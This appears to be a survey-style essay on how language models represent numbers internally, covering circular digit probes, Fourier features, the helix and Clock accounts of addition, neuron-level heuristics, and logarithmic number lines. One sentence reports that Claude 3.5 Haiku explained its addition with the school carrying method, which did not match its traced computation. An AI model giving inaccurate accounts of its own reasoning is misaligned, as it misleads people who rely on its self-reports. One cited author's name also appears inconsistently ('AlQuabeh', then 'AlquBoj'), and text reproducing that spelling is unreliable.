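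*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* found that the precision of a model's number embeddings explains a large portion of its mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and that adjusting the embeddings towards the pattern found by the paper's probe can reduce those mistakes. But that pattern was wave-like and not specific to decimal digits. Scattered errors are therefore a good reason to look for digits inside a model, but poor evidence that it stores numbers as digits.

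### Reading the digits

Levy and Geva looked for them with circular probes. For a digit *t* in base *b*, the probe is the matrix **P** with two rows that minimises

Σ ‖**Ph** − circle(*t*)‖², with circle(*t*) = (cos 2π*t*/*b*, sin 2π*t*/*b*)

where **h** is the activation at the last token of a number and the sum runs over the training numbers. To read a digit, they converted the two outputs to an angle and multiplied by *b*/2π:

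digit = (*b*/2π) · atan2(**Ph**)

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B every number up to 2,000 on its own. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. The held-out numbers are essential because a probe with 4,096 weights per output can fit 1,800 examples perfectly even if there is no pattern to find.

Levy and Geva tried every base from 2 to 14, plus 1,000 and 2,000. In base 2,000, the entire number is a single digit. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the share of correct predictions for some of these bases, averaged over layers 3 and up, with the best layer in brackets.

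| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 (0.24) | 0.13 (0.28) |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.22) |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 (0.84) | 0.72 (0.98) |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.08) |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 (0.96) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 (0.10) | 0.06 (0.18) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.03) |

The comparison is slightly unfair to small bases, where numbers have more digits and all of them must be correct. But base 13 needs only three correct digits and still averages 0.06, so the advantage of base 10 is real. That advantage is surprising in Llama, because its tokenizer does not split 375 into digits.

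The near-zero score for the whole value is less informative. On a circle with 2,000 positions, neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart, so the probe has to be accurate to within 0.09°. For a decimal digit, it can be off by up to 18°, 200 times as much. Levy and Geva correctly conclude only that this reading of the value is too imprecise for exact arithmetic. A rough number line could still be present.

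The 0.91 also doesn't prove that the tens and hundreds digits have their own circles, since a probe for the tens digit would also succeed on a Fourier feature of period 100. As further evidence, Levy and Geva plotted Llama's layer-2 activations for 0 to 999 along the two directions in which they vary most. The numbers formed two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the whole range. But the ends of a half circle are far apart, while 9 sits next to 0 on a digit circle, so these shapes look at least as much like a bent number line. The evidence is better for the tens digit. When Levy and Geva averaged the layer-5 activations of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages formed a circular pattern.

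The probes also worked to some extent on number words. Levy and Geva trained the Llama probes only on numerals, then tested them on "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied between layers and peaked in layer 14 at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words). That is far above chance, although choosing the best layer using the same 51 words inflates the result.

### Why base 5 does well

Levy and Geva remark on the high score for base 5 but do not explain it. One reason is that 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit of a number fixes its last base-5 digit. For example, every number ending in 3 or 8 in decimal ends in 3 in base 5. Similarly, the last two decimal digits fix the last two base-5 digits because 25 divides 100, and so on. In base 7, even the last digit depends on all the decimal digits. Base 2 has the same advantage as base 5, but a probe has to get eleven digits right. Gould and colleagues saw a similar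 pattern in Pythia. On held-out number tokens, probes for the remainder after dividing by 2, 4, 5 or 20 did as well as the probe for 10. The probe for 10 was still the best on other kinds of token.

Divisibility can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe can only add together separate contributions from the features a model stores. Suppose that a model stored only a number's decimal digits, each separately. In base 5, 30 is 110 and 35 is 120. The middle digit depends on the tens digit and on whether the units digit is at least 5, and going from 34 to 35 turns its angle on the circle by 72°. The direction in which the point moves depends on its starting position, and therefore on the tens digit, so no fixed contribution from the units digit can produce the move. The best-fitting probe would predict a point halfway between the two possible answers and get about half of them wrong.

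If the activations encoded only separate decimal digits, the probes should have read whole numbers in base 5 less than half the time. Their accuracy averaged 0.67 and 0.72, and reached 0.98 in Mistral's best layer. The decimal digits can be read from the activations, but the activations seem to also contain something that depends on the tens and units digits together. A Fourier feature of period 25 could explain the result, and so could other mixtures of the two digits.

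### Turning 375 into 325

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it questions of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. In layer 3, they reversed the part of the activation that lies along the two directions of a digit's probe. For the tens digit, this half turn should change 375 into 325. They chose layer 3 because the probes are already accurate there, while information about the number should not yet have reached the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and for each of the three digits.

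However, they tested the reversal only with the reversed part scaled up by a factor of 19. They reasoned that if the model holds other copies of the number, a stronger signal would outweigh them. They found the factor by searching for the largest one at which the model still answered with a number. An edit this large can show that the directions influence the answer, but not that the model relies on them at their normal strength.

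Levy and Geva counted an answer as exact if the chosen digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same. They called an answer "close" if it was nearer to the intended number than an error of 1 in the edited digit would be. They can't have applied this rule literally, because for the units digit only the intended number is nearer than 1. The exact and close rates would then be equal, but they report 15% and 50%. Their example of a close answer is a digit that changed but ended up off by 1, so an error of exactly 1 in the edited digit must also count as close.

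Under that reading, a random number below 1,000 would count as close for the hundreds digit about a fifth of the time, because any answer within 100 of the target counts.

| Digit flipped | Exact | Close | Close, if the answer is a random number | Exact and close, if only the edited digit is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19.1% | 10% and 28% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2.1% | 10% and 28% |
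| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% | 10% and 28% |

The published version of the paper gives a random baseline of 0.1%, the chance of picking one particular number out of 1,000. This baseline applies only to exact answers, and even for those it is too low. If the edit destroyed the tens digit and the model chose a new one at random, the model would still produce the target 10% of the time, which is the rate Levy and Geva observed. The last column of the table gives this stricter baseline. It is somewhat too strict, because it assumes that an edit of this size always leaves the other two digits intact, which it probably doesn't.

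The close answers are therefore the better evidence. Their rates of 47% to 50% are well above the 28% that a scrambled digit would give, so the edits seem to push the digit roughly half a turn around the circle. The hundreds digit has a much smaller margin over a random number than the other two digits do, and a rough change in the number's size would also explain some of its close answers.

Levy and Geva also tried a linear edit based on the method of Zhu and colleagues, adjusted to aim at a specific number. It gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. They do not describe searching for the best strength for this edit, as they did for the circular edit, or report how often its results were close. If numbers lie on a line, the edit should produce near misses, so the rate of close results would have been the fairer comparison.

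A model can answer "375 + 0 =" by copying, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it adds 375 to another number. Levy and Geva showed only that probes can read the digits precisely enough for arithmetic, which is weaker than their claim that digit circles are "sufficient for arithmetic".

### Noise, and room for other representations

Levy and Geva argue that a model would store digits separately because this makes numbers more robust to noise. An error of 1% turns a stored value of 120 into 121, but it turns separately stored digits into 1.01, 2.02 and 0, which still round correctly. They suggest that the digits are decimal because decimal digits are often useful to a model in its training data.

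The example assumes that noise grows with the value, but the argument also works without that assumption. If the line runs from −1 to 1 and each circle has radius 1, both need activations of similar size. A thousand numbers spaced evenly on the line are 0.002 apart, so noise of just over 0.001 can turn 120 into 121. Neighbouring digits on a circle are 36° apart, so noise has to move the point by at least 0.31 (the sine of 18°) to change a digit. The circles therefore tolerate about 300 times as much noise, but they use six dimensions instead of one.

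The argument has two gaps. First, noise that builds up over many steps will eventually exceed 0.31 as well, unless the model moves each point back to the nearest digit along the way. Levy and Geva say the model can do this, but they did not look for a mechanism. Second, the argument supports Fourier features of periods 10, 100 and 1,000 just as much as digit circles, because once the period-10 circle has fixed the last digit, the ten remaining candidates on the period-100 circle are also 36° apart.

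Most of Levy and Geva's edits missed the exact target. They suggest that some information may have moved on before layer 3, or that the model may have "secondary representations" of the number alongside the digit circles. They tested only whole numbers and left fractions to later work.

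## Lines and circles combined in a helix, 2024 to 2025

A year before Levy and Geva's work, researchers had already found numbers on circles in a small network that adds by rotation. The network did modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Circles suit this task, so the result left open whether a language model would use them for ordinary sums.

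### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the training pairs and answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network had learned.

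The network turns each number *a* into cos *wa* and sin *wa* for five values of *w*. Each *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, so these are Fourier features with periods between about 2.2 and 8.1. The later parts of the network combine the two numbers using the standard rules for adding angles:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

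The last step scores each candidate answer *c* by summing cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) over the five values of *w*. Only the right answer scores well on all five, getting the maximum of 1 from each. A single frequency would not be enough, since with *k* = 14 an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%. The cosines and sines take up ten directions in the MLP's activations, and removing those directions made the network do worse than guessing.

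This is among the most complete explanations of how a network adds, but it covers only one small network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other researchers later named the method the "Clock", and that different training settings can lead to different methods for the same task. Theorists are still working on why training produces Fourier features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some of the randomly initialised frequencies come to dominate the others.

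### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found circles in language models not trained on modular addition, using a search that didn't specify a shape in advance. With sparse autoencoders, they broke down the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into features, grouped the features that point in similar directions, and measured how hard each group was to split into simpler parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this measure, and all three were circles.

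They then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so it can't use its circles for this task even though they are decodable.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to the starting day or month, moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire activation. A circle they had found with the autoencoder, without fitting it to the question, worked nearly as well. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

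Later layers therefore take the starting day from the circle, but this does not show that they add the two days by rotating it. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, later found that Llama 3.1 8B answers month questions through a general module for adding numbers instead.

It is also unclear whether the weekdays form a continuous circle or just seven points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle is continuous. But the extra words may shift the positions of all seven days together. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests this with web passages that end in a weekday, replacing the last word with each of the seven days in turn, and favours seven separate spokes over a ring. The dispute matters for numbers too,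 because a circle's good fit to a set of points is little evidence about the space between them.

### Coarse size and last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic patterns in ordinary addition as well, although sums such as 15 + 93 do not wrap around as calendar sums do. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They measured each layer's contribution by converting its attention and MLP outputs directly into scores for every possible answer from 0 to 520.

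For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Most MLPs also raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues call the contributions based on remainders "classification" and those based on closeness "approximation". Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

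Zhou and colleagues then split the scores into waves of different periods. A wave with period 520 has a very broad peak. If it peaks at 108, then 113 still gets 99.8% of the maximum, so this wave can give the rough size of the answer but not its exact value. A wave with period 10 that peaks at 108 gives 109 only 81% of the maximum and 113 the lowest possible score, but it scores 98 and 118 as high as 108. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the model was right about whether the answer was odd or even 99.6% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, the model's answers were centred on the correct number but wrong in about 96.5% of cases.

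To test what each part does, they removed either the low frequencies (periods longer than about 10) or the high frequencies (periods of about 10 or less). The model's accuracy was 99.7% before the removal, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High frequencies | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

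The errors were also of the expected kind. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without high frequencies in attention, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the answer and attention mainly classifies it. The last column shows that this division is only partial. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 points when attention still has them, but by a further 51 points when attention has lost them too. The MLPs therefore carry much of the same information about the last digit as attention does. The evidence that the model uses two kinds of information is stronger than the evidence that each kind belongs to one part of the model.

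The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All of these divide 10, so any pattern that repeats every ten numbers could contain them, whether or not it is a circle. If the model had ten unrelated directions, one for each last digit, the same analysis would find periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, with 3.3 as strong as 2.5. But 3.3 was not among the strong periods, which counts against such a code. A period of 3.3 did appear when Zhou and colleagues trained the model on multiplication.

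The model seems to have acquired these patterns from ordinary text, before it was trained on sums. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from scratch, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, with errors no larger than 2, and developed no strong high-frequency waves. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 54% when trained from scratch. When they gave it the pre-trained model's token embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

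The evidence is weaker for models without this extra training. GPT-J and Phi-2, prompted with four worked examples, showed the same periods, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All of the errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10. But digit circles or lost carries can also cause such errors, and Zhou and colleagues could not examine the activations of these two closed models, so it is only a guess that they use Fourier features.

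### Fitting the helix

Zhou and colleagues mostly analysed features in the scores for the answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied the numbers in the question, using GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without extra training. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

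Kantamneni and Tegmark found both linear and periodic structure in GPT-J's activations after the first layer. The direction in which the activations varied most was close to a straight number line from 0 to 99, with a sudden break at 100. Their Fourier analysis showed strong periods of 2, 5 and 10, although the period of 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They also included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

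They combined all this in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

**h**(*a*) = **C** **B**(*a*)ᵀ

**B**(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The matrix **C** has nine columns, each of which is a direction in the residual stream. The first carries the number line and the others carry the four circles. With only one circle, the numbers would form an ordinary helix, going round the circle while moving steadily along the line. The full version shares one line among four circles. (The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions do any work.)

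Kantamneni and Tegmark found **C** by reducing the activations at each layer to 100 dimensions, fitting the formula by linear regression, and converting the result back to the full residual stream. They did not use the answers to the sums in the fit, so it could not be tuned to affect them.

They then checked whether the model could work with the fitted version. They ran it on a sum *a*′ + *b*, replaced the activation at *a*′ with the helix's version of *a*, and measured how much the score (logit) of the answer *a* + *b* rose. They averaged this over 100 pairs of sums. For comparison, they also patched in the following:

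- the actual activation for *a*
- the circles without the line
- the activation's first nine principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most
- a polynomial in *a* of degree nine

They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the result for GPT-J at the layer where each version worked best.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles alone | Principal components | Polynomial |
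|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 (even *a* only) | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Find *x* if *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

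For addition, the helix retains 86% of the effect of the full activation with at most nine numbers in place of 4,096.

### What the line adds

Without the line, the circles still retain 82%. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model mainly uses the Fourier features for addition, but this comparison understates the line's role because the circles can replace most of it. The period-100 circle makes exactly one turn over the numbers 0 to 99, so its angle alone gives the number's size. Across these hundred numbers, a weighted sum of the cosines and sines reproduces about 61% of the variation in *a*. The gap of 0.38 therefore measures only what the line adds to the circles.

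The line would matter more for larger numbers. All four periods divide 100, so 52 and 152 are at the same point on every circle. Sums of two numbers up to 99 can reach 198, so the model must use something other than these circles to determine whether the answer is above 99. A line could do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons whose effect on the answer had a period of about 200, which would work too.

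The polynomial's low score is better evidence against the number-line account, because the polynomial includes the line and can bend it smoothly in many ways, yet it retains only 37% of the effect on addition. A smooth curve represents a number's rough size well but its last digit poorly.

The smooth curve probably ties with the helix on division by 5 because the answer depends mostly on the number's size. Every number from 35 to 39 gives 7, so the number's position within each group of five, which the period-5 circle records, doesn't matter. For the remainder after dividing by 2, the line is useless, and the circles do as well without it.

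The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and finding *x*. Principal components capture whatever varies most in the activations, while the helix captures only what its formula can express. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that these tasks use structure in the activations that the helix misses. Finding *x* only requires repeating *a*, so the missing structure might be information about the token itself, although they did not test this. The helix is also at a disadvantage in multiplication because all the numbers in that task are even, so its period-2 cosine is always 1 and can't distinguish them.

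Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could add with the line alone. They fitted a straight line to the activations of 0 to 99, with an *R*² of 0.997, and added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time. The nearly perfect fit still had a typical error of about 1.6, which made it too imprecise for arithmetic, as with the probes of Zhu and colleagues.

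### Controls

A formula with nine functions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether their helix reflected real structure in the activations. When they shuffled which number went with which activation and refitted the helix, patching it in no longer restored the answer. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still did better than the principal components on the other 20%. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J's activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

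In another test, they fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to all numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where the numbers they had left out (3, 13, ..., 93) fell. Each landed roughly in its proper place, with 93 between 89 and 95. On a circle for the tens digit, 93 and 95 would share one point. The result therefore supports a period-100 feature over Levy and Geva's digit circle, at least in GPT-J.

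These controls make it very likely that GPT-J uses the information in the helix when it adds. They provide less evidence about the individual circles, because each patch replaced the line and all the circles together. A more specific test would be to rotate only the period-10 circle and check that only the last digit changes.

### Adding 17 and 35 by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm. For 17 + 35, the model adds the two numbers' angles on every circle:

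| Period | Angle for 17 | Angle for 35 | Sum of the angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 after dividing by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | ends in 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 126° | 187.2° | 52 |

Adding 17 and 35 on the period-100 circle requires no separate carry step. On that circle, 17 is seven-tenths of the way from 10 to 20 and 35 is halfway from 30 to 40, so their angles add up to the angle for 52. If each digit had its own circle, the tens digits 1 and 3 would give 4, and the model would need another way to add the 1 carried from 7 + 5 = 12.

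If the period-100 angle is exact, it is enough to give the answer, and the other circles help only when there is noise. An error of 5° on the period-100 circle changes 52 to about 53.4, while the same error on the period-10 circle changes 2 to about 2.14, which still rounds to 2. Combining the two circles gives 52, the number ending in 2 that is closest to 53.4.

The combination fails when the error on either circle exceeds 18°. If the period-100 angle is 20° too large, it points to 57.6, and the closest number ending in 2 is 62 instead of the correct 52. If the period-10 angle is 20° too large, the last digit becomes 3 and the answer is 53.

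GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Failing to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the errors to occur in those cases. They think the mistakes arise when the model converts the helix into an answer. The model's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. A general slope in favour of smaller numbers would explain why 10 too low is the more common error.

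### Where GPT-J does the addition

The main evidence that the model adds by rotation is a helix for the sum at the last token of the question. Helices for the two numbers being added, such as 17 and 35, do not show that it adds this way. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix for *a* + *b* with nine parameters reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

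Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how this helix arises:

- A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into the helix for *a* + *b*.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

A small part of the model does most of the addition. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 28 MLPs were enough for 95%. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. The inputs to these neurons varied with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with values calculated from a helix-like formula, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

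Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes the products, such as cos *wa* cos *wb*, that are needed to add two angles. Other methods can also produce the helix for *a* + *b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the "Pizza" algorithm, which other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. The evidence for the helix for the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rotation thought to produce it.

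The Clock explains addition least well in Llama3.1-8B, which was by far the most accurate of the three models. Llama's helix for the first number worked well, but its helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, as well as GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied later. They tested the models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers up to 1,000 for Llama.

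In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, counting a match when more than 60% of the questions that most strongly activated the neuron fit the rule.

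They also tested whether the rules matter. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other questions fell by less. When they switched off neurons for several rules that applied to the same question, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

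The two accounts largely describe different stages of the same process. The helix account covers how activations store numbers, and the heuristics account covers what individual neurons do with them. A neuron for even numbers could get its information from the period-2 feature, and one for answers ending in 8 could get it from the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

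A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 fits the helix less well. If it relied only on circles with periods of 100 or less, it would respond again between 250 and 280. It therefore needs a number line, a circle with a longer period or some other source of information. Kantamneni and Tegmark would not have encountered the problem in this form, because they used numbers no larger than 99, so no sum exceeded 198. They do note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama look different from those in GPT-J.

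The remaining disagreement is whether these neurons together amount to an algorithm. If a model rotates angles, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules could have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such gaps and found none. The questions that Llama got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected something similar in GPT-J, where the errors also seemed to come from the final scores.

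### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They used a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). The method trains a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive, then replaces the MLPs with this network. An "attribution graph" shows which features activate which others for a given question.

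For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One handled the rough size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that particular combination, which in turn activated one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. (Asked how it got there, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.)

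The period-100 circle likewise represents approximate size and the period-10 circle the exact last digit, as do the low and high frequencies in GPT-2-XL. In all three cases, the model combines the two, and the size only has to be accurate to within 5. This agreement across different models and methods is stronger evidence than any one study.

The accounts differ on how the model gets the last digit. The Anthropic researchers describe the feature for 6 and 9 as an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, whereas the Clock adds two angles. But the researchers' method may favour tables, because it looks for features that are rarely active and can split a smooth circle into ten separate features, one for each digit. Engels and colleagues found their circles by recombining such features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives another reason for caution.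 It applied the method to a task in GPT-2 Small whose mechanism was partly known and found sensible features, but they split the computation somewhat differently from the model's own neurons.

Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. For instance, it helped predict the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, where the year before the journal's founding was 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so Claude uses this feature to choose the last digit. The result fits both a lookup table and adding angles on a circle, since on a circle with period 10 the same edit would move the sum from 180° (5) to 288° (8).

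## Whether the number line is even or logarithmic, 2025 to early 2026

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the main direction in GPT-J's activations is close to an evenly spaced line from 0 to 99. Zhu and colleagues had fitted a logarithmic line to numbers of up to ten digits, without comparing it with an even one. In 2025 and early 2026, other researchers measured the spacing itself. Most of them found that larger numbers are closer together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale, but it is hard to separate the effect of a number's size from that of its length in their experiments.

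An earlier sign of this crowding appeared in ALBERT, a small relative of BERT. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) reports that ALBERT's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 100 form a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together.

### The gaps between powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested six models on numbers near powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on. Each prompt gave three examples of a number repeated after an equals sign, then a fourth number for the model to copy, as in "12=12, 1003=1003, 95=95, 104=". They recorded the activation at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

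They then projected these activations onto the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and averaged the positions within each group. If *d*ᵢ is the gap between one group's average and the next, the scaling index β is the value that, together with a constant α, minimises

Σ (*d*ᵢ − αβⁱ)²

On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line the two gaps are equal, so β is 1. A β below 1 means the gaps shrink, so the line is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

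Larger numbers are also longer, so AlquBoj and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings that had as many letters as the numbers had tokens. They treated each string as a number in base 26, which generally ranks longer strings higher. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between value and position on the first principal component, where 1 means perfect order. The supervised β comes from a partial least squares regression trained to predict the numbers.

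| Model | β, principal component | β, supervised | Order of numbers | Order of letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

On the principal component, β is far from 10 in every model, but the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers are barely in order. The supervised regression raised that model's order correlation to 0.93, so its activations do encode the order of the numbers, but not along the direction in which they vary most.

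The supervised values of β are all larger, and Mistral's is so uncertain (±8.28) that it is consistent with anything from moderate compression to even spacing. AlquBoj and colleagues argue that the regression pulls the spacing towards its evenly spaced target. They are right about the regression, because with a handful of group averages in thousands of dimensions, some direction will usually produce any spacing we like. But the first principal component accounts for only 31% to 60% of the variation, so much of the distance between numbers lies in other directions. β describes the spacing along a single direction, and its value for the same activations depends on which direction is chosen.

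### Size or length?

A direction that encoded only a number's digit count would pass both of these tests. The numbers from 1 to 20 have 1.55 digits on average, those from 81 to 120 have 2.53, and those from 981 to 1,020 have 3.53. The gaps between these averages are almost equal, so β would be very close to 1. With equal samples from three or more groups, the order correlation would be about 0.96 or higher.

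The letter strings only partly rule this out. In GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B they were poorly ordered, so length alone does not produce a line in those models. In Pythia and Mistral, however, the order correlation for letters was 0.89, and Pythia's β was similar for letters (0.53) and numbers (0.54). AlquBoj and colleagues point out that the first component captured less of the variation for letters than for numbers in every model. That component could still represent the length of the numbers.

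Comparing numbers of the same length would be a better test. AlquBoj and colleagues came close to this when they asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities, which mostly have four digits. In Llama 3.1 8B, a supervised projection of the activations had an order correlation of 0.84 and a β of 0.50. But the groups of years were not centred on powers of ten, so β has a different meaning here. If each group covered an equal span of years, an even line would give a β of 1 and a logarithmic one slightly less, so 0.50 fits neither. If each group held equally many people, the gaps between groups would shrink on an even line too, because most of the celebrities were probably born recently. In Llama 3.2 1B the order correlation was 0.03, which makes its β meaningless.

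AlquBoj and colleagues had posted no revised version of the paper by January 2026.

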